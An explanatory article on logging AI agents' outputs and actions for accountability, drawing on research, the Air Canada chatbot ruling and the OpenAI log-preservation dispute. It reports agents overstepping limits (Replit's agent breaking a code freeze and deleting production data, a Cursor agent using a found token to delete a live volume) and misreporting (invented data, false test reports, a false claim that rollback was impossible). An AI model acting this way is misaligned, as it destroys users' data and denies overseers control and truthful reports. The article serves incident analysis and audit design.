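# Recording what AI agents send and do: output and delivery logs

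## What a record of an agent's output and delivery contains

An output and delivery log records what an AI agent has sent to people and other systems. It covers the content, the route it took, who or what received it, who authorised it, and the result. Organisations keep these logs so that somebody who was not there can later establish what the agent did and who is responsible for it. This is a bigger problem with agents than with ordinary chatbots, because an agent can issue a refund or send an email itself, while a person reads a chatbot's text and decides whether to act on it.

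### From a model's text to an output

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by calling software tools as well as writing text. Definitions differ on borderline cases. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents, using working tests instead of a definition. Among other things, a product had to be able to make at least three tool calls on its own and have write access to a computer.

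Most current agents are built around a language model, which takes in text and produces more text. The model cannot directly access a database or a mail server. A surrounding program, which developers call the harness, gives the model a list of available tools. When the model's text contains a tool call (a structured request with the tool's name and arguments), the harness runs the tool and returns the result to the model as text. This repeats until the model produces a closing message or the harness stops the run.

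After the model generates a sentence or a tool call, the harness may still block it, hold it for a person's approval, alter it, or crash before delivering it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats the tool call as the boundary where a plan becomes an action visible from outside. The receiving system can still refuse a call after it is sent. *AgentEval* (2026), a method for assessing agents that change stored data, includes a run in which an agent working for a caller named alice asked to close a support ticket but gave "audit" as the resolver. The test environment refused and left its stored data unchanged. The agent asked again under alice's name, and the ticket closed. A log of requests alone would record both attempts but not that only one had worked.

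An agent can also produce outputs that nobody asked for. In one test from *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), eleven models were told to answer a client's complaint by email, and four of them also commented on a linked support ticket. A log of only the requested reply would have left out those comments.

### The refund example

In the invented case used here as a running example, a customer tells a shop's agent in a chat window that the shop has charged them twice for the same order. A shop rule lets the agent refund up to 50 dollars without asking staff. The agent looks up the order, writes a 40-dollar refund to the shop's database, emails the customer a confirmation and replies in the chat that the money is on its way. The refund entry, the email and the chat reply are three final outputs, sent through three delivery channels: a database connection, an email service and the chat window.

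### Five states of delivery

An output is *produced* when the model has generated it. The evidence is the harness's copy of the model's text, which for the refund is a tool call with the customer's account and the amount. The output is *dispatched* when the harness sends it into a channel. The evidence is the timestamped outgoing request, which may differ from the model's text because a template or filter can change the wording.

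The channel has *accepted* the output once the service at the other end acknowledges it with a receipt, such as a transaction number or a mail server's reply code. An email is *delivered* when it reaches the recipient's mailbox, and a database change is *committed* when the database has made it permanent. Proof of either has to come from the receiving system, such as a delivery notice from the recipient's mail system or a row read back from the database. Finally, someone may have *seen* the output or *acted on* it. A reply from the customer would be evidence of that, but often there is no evidence.

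The refund's three outputs can be in different states at the same time. The customer may have read the chat reply while the email is still queued and the database write has timed out. A single status for the whole run, such as "completed", would be wrong for the email and the database write.

Designers of recent agent systems make similar distinctions. *From Proposal to Verified Effect* (2026) describes Praxa, a harness in which an action moves from proposed to admitted to dispatched, and then to verified, failed or uncertain. If the connection times out after dispatch, the action stays uncertain until a check of the receiving system shows whether it took effect. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) separates an action's status from that of the fact it was supposed to bring about, so an action can be acknowledged while its result is still in dispute. Neither lifecycle has a stage for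 a person reading the message, an omission that matters a good deal for an email but little for a database row.

A program can accept a command and report success without committing the change. *RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happened in 158 invocations of command-line programs that ask a question before acting, such as whether the user really wants to delete a file. The researchers ran the commands with the input closed, so that no answer could arrive, and then checked whether the requested action had happened. Of the 156 invocations with a usable result, 18 (11.5%) returned the code for success without having done what the command requested. One was a clean-up command that removed nothing. In 12 more cases, the program went ahead without the confirmation it would normally have sought. Closed input is common, since seven of the eight harnesses tested close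 it when no terminal is attached. But the commands were chosen because they ask questions, so the 11.5% rate is weak evidence about tool calls in general. The paper's distinction between what the process did, what the harness recorded and what the agent reported applies more widely. A log can easily mix these up, and an agent's report can be false even when the harness's record is sound.

A delayed request can also corrupt the state after a change has been committed. Suppose the harness sends a request, gets no response, and sends it again. The second attempt succeeds and the system acknowledges it, but then the delayed first attempt arrives. *Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools* (2026) therefore tests whether the state is right once all attempts have stopped, and whether an older attempt can still corrupt it after the system has acknowledged completion. In the refund example, a late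 first attempt could pay the customer a second 40 dollars, and a log that stopped at the first receipt would not show it.

### The parts of the record

Each of the five states needs its own evidence, and accountability also requires a record of who was responsible for the act. The table lists the parts of a complete record.

| Part | What it holds | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Run and agent identity | An identifier for the agent and one for the run, shared by all the run's outputs | Who acted? |
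| Model and configuration version | The model, instructions, tools and settings in force at the time | Who acted, and in what form? |
| Authority | The person who requested or approved the act, or the rule that allowed it | For whom? |
| Exact content or its hash | The message or database change as sent, or a fingerprint computed from it | What exactly was sent? |
| Channel | The chat window, database connection, email service or other route | Where did it go? |
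| Recipient or target | The address, account or database row | Where did it go? |
| Times | A separate time for each state the output reached | When, and in what order? |
| Receipt | The receiving system's own confirmation | Did the channel take it? |
| Effect | The state of the target before and after | Did it take effect? |
| Later corrections | Bounces, reversals and retractions, as new entries | Does it still stand? |

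The version matters because the same agent may behave differently after an update. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) ask for the exact model and system version in every incident report, to group incidents from the same system and let investigators re-run the case. To record the effect of an agent's action, they want developers to retain the state of the tool (for example, the contents of a shopping cart) before, during and after the agent uses it.

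Ordinary logs most often lack a record of who authorised the action. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) give "payment executed" as a typical entry, which shows that money moved but not who approved it. Their paper, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. Its sample record of a calendar booking lists the agent as actor, the user it acted for, the target service, the operation, and the scope and expiry of the permission. A 2026 industry survey cited by Surapani and colleagues found that only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments.

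An agent can have permission to act without having good reason to. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) gives the example of a refund that depends on the charge being a duplicate, still eligible and of the stated amount. An agent that checked none of this may still issue a refund that happens to be valid. An auditor can catch this only if the record links the output to what the agent had looked up beforehand. The record should also include blocked attempts. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent whose first email fails a policy check and whose reworded version is sent after a person approves it. If the log contained only the sent email, an auditor could not tell whether the agent had complied from the start or found a way around the rule.

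Recording content creates a conflict with privacy. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), another IETF draft, keeps raw personal data out of the log and offers hashes of inputs and outputs instead. A hash is a short string computed from a piece of content, and any change to the content almost certainly changes the string. It can confirm that a copy of an email is genuine, but nobody can rebuild the email from it, so this approach works only as long as someone keeps the original. Nian and colleagues distinguish actions that a log covers from actions that an auditor can reconstruct from it. An entry showing that an agent queried a database, but omitting the query and the answer, covers the action but gives an auditor little to reconstruct it from. An entry that holds only a hash has much the same limitation if the original is lost.

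Sharif's draft also shows how much is still missing from records of delivery. Its twelve mandatory fields include the agent's identity and version, the session, the time, the type of action and the outcome. No field, mandatory or optional, is dedicated to the channel or the recipient, so those details would have to go into a general-purpose object whose contents vary with the type of action. The outcome field allows "success", "failure", "timeout", "denied" and "escalated", but has no value for a message that the channel has accepted and not delivered. "Success" means that the agent had clearance to proceed if the entry was written before the act, and that the action completed if it was written afterwards. A separate field records when the entry was written relative to the act, and a reader who overlooks it could mistake a permission for a result.

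Leaving out one field can do more damage than logging too few events. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field missing from every relevant entry, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent complied, however many entries there are. For example, a log of ten thousand refunds without their amounts could not show whether any of them exceeded the shop's 50-dollar limit.

Kühlewind and Birkholz want the user's side, the agent and the receiving service each to record its own part, with a shared identifier to join the records. They argue that an agent's own records are useful operating data but cannot alone give a third party proof that the agent's operator is unable to deny. For the refund, the database's transaction record and the mail service's log are therefore stronger evidence than the agent's note that it has paid and written to the customer. They acknowledge that this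 design cannot help if the receiving service refuses to record what happened.

### Traces and audit trails

Developers commonly keep a trace of each run, a set of linked, timed records of all its steps, to find out why something broke. An audit trail lets someone other than its author check what happened and who authorised it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) defines an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record that ties technical events to approvals, waivers and named owners. Tamper-evident means that later changes can be detected, for instance because each entry contains a hash of the one before. The paper's own scheme covers a model's training, release and monitoring more than single emails or refunds, but the definition applies to those too.

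A trace is a poor substitute for an audit trail because developers can usually edit it and seldom keep it for long, though it may well hold more detail, including every document the agent opened on the way. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends in *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* keeping debugging logs for 7 to 14 days, and compliance logs for one to seven years in storage that prevents alteration. A customer who notices two months later that the 40 dollars never arrived would find the trace gone. Ojewale and colleagues note that an audit trail establishes the order of events but not whether one caused another.

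### An early proposal and what came of it

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is an early discussion of logging agents' activity for outsiders. It examines three measures: identifiers that mark an output as coming from an agent, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. Both the deployer (the organisation that runs the agent for its users) and the tool providers would keep logs, since each sees something different. The deployer can generally access all the agent's outputs, while a mail service sees only the mail. Higher risk would justify more detailed logs. The paper does not call for immediate adoption, and its main concern is privacy, because if agents take over much of what people do, a log of the agent is close to a log of its user, which governments and deployers could abuse. It suggests limiting how many records an outside party may see and in how much detail.

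Others have since developed the proposal further than companies have implemented it. Ezell and colleagues turned the logging part into a list of what to keep for investigators. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has developers build the logging and deployers protect the logs and adapt them to their own use. Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 agents they studied gave users detailed traces of actions, while 12 offered no monitoring of usage or only a notice when the user reached a limit. Seven published stable identifiers that let a website recognise the agent, and one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its web requests cryptographically. For 21, they found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were dealing with an AI. These counts rest on public documents and correspondence with developers, so some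 companies may log more than they publish. Common formats are even less developed. The two IETF drafts are proposals by individuals, and each lapses after six months unless its authors renew it.

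## Chat replies as evidence: Air Canada's chatbot and the ChatGPT log order

People have already sued over what chatbots wrote, and the operators' records settled little, even though a chat reply is only text and seems the easiest of the refund example's three outputs to record. An Air Canada customer won damages in 2024 with a screenshot of a chatbot's reply, and the decision mentions no log from the airline. In New York, publishers suing OpenAI over copyright wanted to search ChatGPT's replies, and a court ordered the company to keep even the conversations that users had deleted.

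### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), the decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, quotes the reply, which told customers who had already travelled that they could still claim the reduced fare by completing a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the airline's site, which said the reduced fare could not be claimed after the trip. Moffatt booked a flight each way, applied for the partial refund on 17 November, and exchanged emails with the airline over the winter without getting it.

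Moffatt's own screenshot was the proof of what the chatbot had written. Moffatt emailed it to Air Canada in February 2023, and three days later an employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words". After that, nobody disputed the text. The airline did not tell the tribunal what kind of system the chatbot was. It supplied a screenshot of part of a webpage, and Rivers had to infer that this was the page the chatbot had linked to.

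A screenshot is fairly weak evidence, because anyone can edit one and it may leave out what came before. This one was enough because the airline had admitted the words. If Air Canada had denied them, Rivers would have had to decide whether the screenshot or the denial was more likely to be true.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was on a linked page. Rivers answered that the airline had given no reason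 why a customer should trust that page over the chatbot, or check one part of the site against another. Moffatt had therefore proved negligent misrepresentation, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its statement accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money.

Air Canada lost several smaller points because it produced no documents. It relied on its contract terms without supplying them, so that defence failed. It offered no evidence of the bereavement fare, so Rivers accepted the figure of about $380 a flight that Moffatt remembered from a phone call with an employee. It wanted credit for a $200 coupon but had no evidence that Moffatt had accepted it. The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages (in Canadian dollars), or $812.02 with interest and fees. The decision contains two addition errors of $10 each, and correcting them would bring the damages to $670.88.

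Moffatt's conversation was almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and nothing in the decision suggests that the chatbot could do more than answer questions. The tribunal also has limited authority. It hears small claims of up to $5,000, as the law firm Lerners notes, and its decisions do not bind the courts. A legal commentary, also titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Still, Rivers's reasoning does not depend on how the software composed its words, so it applies at least as well to replies from today's agents. Under that reasoning, a shop whose agent tells a customer that a refund is coming has made that statement itself. The ruling is less helpful when the two sides disagree about what the reply was.

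### What the record of a chat reply must hold

To contest such a case, an operator needs to know what the customer's screen displayed. A filter may have removed a card number from the model's text or replaced the whole answer with a refusal. Most chat services also stream replies, displaying the words as the model produces them. If the connection drops after "you can claim the reduced fare" and before "but only if you apply before you travel", the customer has read a false statement, even though the full reply stored on the server is true. A filter may also withdraw a reply after half of it has appeared.

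The link in Moffatt's chat also mattered, because the airline's best point was that the reply linked to the correct rule. A plain-text log would have left the link out. The operator also needs a copy of the linked page as it stood that day, because companies edit their pages. The log needs to identify the interface the customer used, because a phone app may hide a link or a warning that the website displays. It also needs to identify the session, so that a reader can tell which question a reply answered.

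The table fills in these fields for the refund example. The details are invented.

| Field | What it can settle | Entry for the refund reply |
|---|---|---|
| Session and position | Which question the reply answered | Session 5521, third reply, to a complaint of a double charge |
| Text as generated | Whether the model or a later step caused an error | Hash only, because the text contained a full card number |
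| Changes by filters | Why the two texts differ | Card-number filter, version 12, removed all but the last four digits |
| Text as displayed | What the customer could read | "I have refunded $40 to your card ending 9010. The money is on its way." |
| Links shown | What else the reply led to | Refund policy page, with a copy of that day's version |
| Streaming | Whether the whole reply arrived | Complete; the browser confirmed the last words |
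| Times | What the customer knew, and when | Sent 14:02:08, display complete 14:02:11 |
| Interface | How the reply looked | Website chat window, desktop, English |

The browser's confirmation is better evidence than the server's record of sending the text, although the confirmation comes from the shop's own software running on the customer's machine. The whole row shows that the shop told the customer about a refund, but doesn't show that the money moved.

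### The order to preserve ChatGPT's logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in late 2023, and other news organisations joined the suit (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). Part of the case concerns the publishers' claim that ChatGPT reproduces their articles in its outputs, both from its training and from web pages it fetches while answering. The evidence for or against this claim is in OpenAI's output logs, the stored conversations between ChatGPT and its users.

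In January 2025 the publishers asked Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case, to make OpenAI keep all of these logs. Wang refused, but asked whether the company could set aside the chats that users wanted deleted, or anonymise them. By May OpenAI had not told the court whether it would, and the publishers had submitted figures suggesting that it was deleting a significant number of chats. On 13 May Wang ordered the company to preserve and segregate all output log data that it would otherwise delete from then on (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). The order applied even where a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

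OpenAI objected the next day. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the order forced it to disregard legal, contractual, regulatory and ethical commitments to hundreds of millions of people and to businesses, schools and governments. Wang denied OpenAI's request for reconsideration on 16 May but allowed it to ask again. Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reports that Wang said repeatedly at a hearing later that month that the data would not become public and that the order was "not forever".

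The company then went to Sidney Stein, the district judge in charge of the case, who upheld the order on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported that Stein thought it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they have used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. If so, the chats left after ordinary deletion would understate the infringement. The inference is plausible, but it is only a guess about motives, since people also delete chats about their health or their employer.

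The two sides agreed to end OpenAI's duty to keep new data as of 26 September 2025, and the court recorded the agreement in its *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI must still keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It must also continue to preserve logs from accounts linked to web domains the publishers named, wherever the users are. Like any party to a US lawsuit, it must still keep relevant evidence.

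### The 20 million conversations

By then the two sides were disputing how much of the stored material the publishers could see. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the company's running account of the case, the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The publishers later asked for a sample of 120 million and accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million as a first step. This random sample covered December 2022 to November 2024. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reported that it excluded business and education customers and users of the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls OpenAI's models.

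OpenAI then declined to hand over the whole sample and offered instead to search it for conversations involving the publishers. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. The News Plaintiffs (2025), as the publishers call themselves in court, told Wang that the privacy concern was "simply a pretext". In its formal objection, OpenAI (2025) cited an article by the legal scholar Paul Ohm on the failure of anonymisation. Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026, rejecting both the privacy objection and the proposed search, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes Stein as writing that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the logs' relevance.

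OpenAI had already delivered a first version in December, after an AI tool made more than 19 billion redactions, or roughly a thousand for each conversation. Wang called the result "unusable". A version with fewer redactions followed on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. These details come from the motion for sanctions that the News Plaintiffs (2026) filed on 9 July, a partly blacked-out document that argues one side's case. The motion accuses OpenAI of much more:

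- It compressed tens of billions of consumer conversations after the suit began, which made them unsearchable, and destroyed nearly all its API logs.
- It went on deleting after the May 2025 order, so that about 5% of the conversations chosen for the sample no longer existed and it had to substitute others.
- It told the court that it had no means of searching its logs for the publishers' articles, although its engineers had built tools to test for copied text.

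The motion says substitutions affected 10% of the sample, including some that OpenAI attributed to a processing error, but the separate figures it gives add up to closer to 9%. The publishers also claim the substitutions left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched web pages.

OpenAI denies wrongdoing. In its August reply, it accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026), and pointed to the hundreds of hours and millions of dollars it had spent producing evidence. Mealey's' *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) says OpenAI argues that the publishers have mischaracterised events and attacked routine practice. The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion.

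The court has not decided the main question either, which is whether OpenAI's copying was fair use, the US exception that allows some copying without permission. Rijo (2026) reported on 2 November, in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, that both sides were waiting for a ruling. The logs could matter to that ruling. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told the court that training the models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not.

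In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a further 88 million logs from before the company introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The amount of copied text in those logs would not reliably show what users saw after the filter was introduced, so investigators need a record of which filter was running when. In a March 2025 letter quoted in the sanctions motion, OpenAI's lawyers said the company had no documentation explaining all the fields in its conversation logs, so an outsider could have every entry and still not know what some of them mean.

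The exclusion of API customers also matters for anyone who runs an agent, because a shop's agent would usually reach a provider's model through an API. If the allegation about destroyed API logs is right, the provider may have no record left when a dispute begins. The only records would then be the shop's and the customer's.

### How much text to keep

The main reason to keep the full text of replies is that nobody knows in advance which words will matter. In Moffatt's case, they were the few that extended the offer to people who had already travelled. A log entry recording only that the chatbot had answered a question about bereavement fares would have been accurate, but useless without those words. A hash of the reply would have been only slightly better, because the airline could have typed out the text in the screenshot and compared hashes, but a missing space or hidden formatting would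 have produced a mismatch even if the wording was identical.

The text also has to last. Moffatt sent the screenshot 86 days after the chat, and the tribunal ruled a year after that. A debugging trace would have been gone by then, and so would the searchable copy of a ChatGPT conversation. According to the publishers' motion, OpenAI keeps that copy for 30 days before deleting or compressing it.

But a court can order a company to hand over whatever it has kept. According to the sanctions motion, Stein upheld the production order partly because users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily and the company retained them in the normal course of business, so their privacy interest was weaker than that of people whose calls the government had recorded. On that reasoning, a company weakens its users' claim to privacy by storing what they write. Stored text can also be misused without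 a court's involvement. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reported that two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action in September 2026, alleging that outside contractors had reviewed millions of conversations without users' consent. Encryption would limit who can read the text, but a court can still order a company that holds the key to produce the text.

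Removing personal details afterwards is not always a reliable compromise. People can still be identified if too little is redacted, which is the point OpenAI cited Ohm to make. Redacting too much destroys the evidence, and the publishers complain that even the second version of the sample hid their own names and web domains.

A company that prefers to keep little data must adopt that practice before any dispute arises. Once a party to a US lawsuit should expect that data will be relevant, it must suspend routine deletion. If data is lost anyway, the court may act to repair the harm to the other side. If the party meant to deprive its opponent of the data, the court may also presume that the contents were unfavourable to that party. The tribunal in British Columbia was stricter with Air Canada. Without finding that the airline meant to hide evidence, Rivers inferred that its missing evidence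 on the fare would not have helped its case.

The privacy argument is much stronger in the New York case than in the British Columbia one. Moffatt wanted the tribunal to read Moffatt's own conversation. The airline could have kept that one exchange in full with almost no harm to anyone's privacy, and only for as long as a customer could bring a claim. The publishers wanted millions of ChatGPT conversations with people who had no part in the lawsuit, some of whom had asked for their chats to be deleted. Keeping all of those permanently because some might be evidence is hard to defend.

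For the 40-dollar refund, the shop has good reason to keep the customer's complaint, the displayed reply and the linked policy in full until the deadline for disputing the payment has passed, or longer if a statute requires it. It could delete the rest of the chat much sooner. It could also send the customer a transcript so that neither side has to rely on the other's copy.

A list of the web pages ChatGPT fetched for each reply, stored with that reply, might have helped the publishers. A transcript would not have, because they took part in none of the conversations. OpenAI told the court in January 2025 that it had no way to preserve only the conversations that referred to the publishers' work, a claim the publishers say was false, and the order that followed covered everything. With such a list, OpenAI could have picked out the replies that drew on the Times's pages and left most other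 users' deleted chats alone. It would still have had to search the text for articles that the model reproduced from its training, because the list would not have caught those.

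## Database writes: the Replit deletion

A database can keep its own record of each change, separate from anything the agent writes about it. If someone saves and reads that record, a database write is easier to check than a chat reply. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live data, and most of what the public knows about the cause comes from the agent's own replies, some of which were false.

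### What the agent reported

Replit's service builds and runs software from instructions in plain language, a practice called vibe coding. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people starting software businesses, was using it to build an app. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025), he was enthusiastic at first but soon complained that the agent was hiding bugs behind invented data and false test reports. He declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent was to change nothing without his permission. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. Replit had no way of enforcing a freeze, so the warnings were only text.

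When the data disappeared, the agent at first blamed nobody. 80 Level quotes it as writing that the system had worked when Lemkin last logged in and that something had since "cleared the data". Later the agent wrote that it had run `npm run db:push` without permission. This command normally changes a database's structure to match what the program's code describes, and it can delete data in the process. heise's *Artificial intelligence* quotes the agent as writing that it had "panicked" on seeing that the database appeared empty. 80 Level adds that the agent had thought the command was safe because the tool behind it had reported "No changes detected".

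That confession does not make sense. The command could not have emptied a database that was already empty, and it should have done nothing if there was nothing to change. Perhaps a faulty query returned no rows while the data was still there, and the command then deleted it, or perhaps an earlier command had already deleted it. The remark about panic explains little, since a language model composes such an explanation afterwards and it may be plausible without being true. A timestamped list of the commands the database executed would probably settle the question, but the press accounts rely on screenshots of the conversation.

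Even the date of the deletion is uncertain. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces a post of 18 July in which Lemkin puts it on the previous day, while The Register's sequence of events puts it on the 18th at the earliest. Time zones may explain the difference. The figures for the loss, 1,206 executives and "1,196+" companies, also come from the agent's admission, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. A count from the database would have given an exact number of companies. SaaStr repeats the figures without saying whether anyone counted the rows after recovering them.

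Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed on 20 July that the agent had deleted data from the production database, which holds an app's live data. The agent was supposed to be working in development, where programmers try out changes, but development and production used the same database at the time.

The agent wrongly told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback feature could not restore it. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. The Stack (2025) points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described rollback as covering database changes. Masad said the agent made the error because it lacked access to the right internal documents. The error could have done more harm than the deletion, because a customer who believed the agent would have given up on recoverable data. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he would now challenge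 such a statement instead of relying on it. According to heise, the app was a demonstration, though it held real data, and Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work to the episode.

### What Replit changed

Replit's main remedy was to separate the two databases automatically. A spokesperson told The Cyber Express that developers previously had to set this up themselves, and that the agent could no longer modify production data "under any circumstance". The company also gave the agent access to its recovery documentation and began work on a planning mode, where users can discuss changes without the agent making any. Lemkin had good reason to want something firmer than instructions, since on 20 July the agent broke another freeze seconds after he posted that a freeze was impossible to enforce.

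Replit now offers a separate recovery method for each database. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, customers can return the development database to a saved checkpoint and restore the production database to a chosen moment. The Core plan keeps seven days of history, so customers on that plan need to notice a loss within a week to restore the data this way.

These measures prevent damage or help to repair it, but an investigator also needs to know which database a command reached. According to Replit's current documentation, programs find their database through a setting called `DATABASE_URL`, which points to the development database in the agent's sessions and to the production database in the published app. A log entry that recorded only the setting's name would look the same in both cases. Masad also promised a postmortem (NDTV, 2025), but Replit does not appear to have published one.

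### What a database can show

Databases group changes into transactions, which commit in full or not at all. The following items can form a receipt that does not depend on the agent's account of its work.

| Item | What it shows | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction number | Which group of changes a write belonged to | A transaction that the database later undid can also have a number, so the final status matters |
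| Rows affected | How many records a command added, changed or deleted | Commands that remove or empty a whole table often return no useful count |
| Values before and after | What happened to each record | Developers usually have to switch this on in advance |
| Commit time | When the change became permanent | A "created at" column often holds the time the transaction began |
| Account | Which login the writer used | Several agents and people may share one login |

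Even a log of just the commands run on Lemkin's database and their commit times would have been enough to tell whether `db:push` removed the records or they were already gone. The log might not have included a row count, since a command that changes a database's structure can drop an entire table without counting its rows. In that case, only a copy of the old values or a backup could establish what the customer had lost.

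Audit records are only independent if the agent cannot change them. An agent with permission to delete tables can often delete the table that holds them, so they need to go to a separate system that the agent's login cannot alter.

A database's record of a write also doesn't show whether the data is true. The Register reports that Replit's agent filled a database with 4,000 records of fictional people. The receipt for those writes would have been accurate, since the agent did add 4,000 rows.

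Reading the data back is a good check if it is done in the right place. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes a user who asked Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, to move files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on, and each attempt to move a file deleted it. The agent then listed the old folder, found it empty and declared this stage complete. The old folder would have been empty whether the files had been moved or lost, and only checking the new folder could have shown which had happened. Similarly, the harness should look up the refund itself, because a closed complaint would be very weak evidence that the refund was made.

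### Shared accounts and the PocketOS deletion

Replit's agent identified itself as the author of the deletion. The database's own records might not have identified it, because a login shows only that someone had the password, and organisations often give one password to many programs. If the shop's refund agent, its stock agent, a nightly script and two developers all connect as `shop_app`, the database records `shop_app` for everything they do. The network address may not distinguish them either, because many systems send all their requests through a shared pool of open connections.

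PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, kept its database with the hosting company Railway. On 24 April 2026, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a rehearsal copy of the live system. PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes what happened next in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent ran into a problem with its credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, the disk storage that holds a database's files. It searched for a token, a string that works like a password, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web domain names, but it could also delete volumes. The agent deleted the production volume in nine seconds.

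Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on Railway's blog, that the company's software treated the request exactly as it would have treated a developer's command or an automated script. The token was valid, so the deletion went ahead. By that account, the token alone could not show whether Crane, a script or the agent had sent the request. The evidence linking it to the agent came from the agent's side, including a written confession that Crane obtained afterwards, in which the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The request identified the volume by a string of letters and digits, which would not tell a later reader whether it was the live one.

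Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about how avoidable this was. Crane writes that every Railway token has full permissions and that customers have asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replies that tokens limited to one workspace or project already existed, though the company had not made the choice obvious. A project token would have limited the damage, but one for the project that held the production volume might still have allowed the volume to be deleted. Crane also demands tokens limited by operation, which would protect better because a token for managing domain names doesn't need permission to delete storage.

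The PocketOS case also shows a weakness in relying on a database's receipts. The agent deleted the storage underneath the database, which would also have destroyed any audit table stored there. Crane at first had only a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and email confirmations. Those records survived because other companies held them. Railway later recovered the data, which Crane confirmed on 27 April (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026). More recent backups still existed, but the deletion had made them look unavailable in Railway's dashboard.

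The shop's first remedy is to give each agent its own account with only the permissions it needs, including permission to add refunds. A credential that expires at the end of each run is better, because an agent that finds it in a file months later cannot use it. Neither measure identifies the person behind a change, so the harness has to store the run's identifier next to the change, along with the approver or the rule that allowed the refund. The database checks the login but not these details, so they are only as reliable as the harness.

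### A commit without a reply

Railway responded to the deletion by delaying permanent removal of volumes by 48 hours for requests sent by software, as it already did for those made in its dashboard. A customer, meirelon, later complained in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that Railway answered each deletion request with `"volumeDelete": true` while the volume remained visible. The customer tried five approaches before learning that the first request had worked and that the volume was waiting out its 48 hours. The response would have been clearer if it had described the volume as queued for deletion.

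It is worse to get no receipt at all. In the refund example, suppose that the harness sends the 40-dollar refund and waits three seconds for an answer:

1. The harness sends the command to add a refund.
2. The database adds the row and commits it.
3. The database sends its acknowledgement, but the connection fails before the reply arrives.
4. The three seconds run out, and the harness records a timeout.

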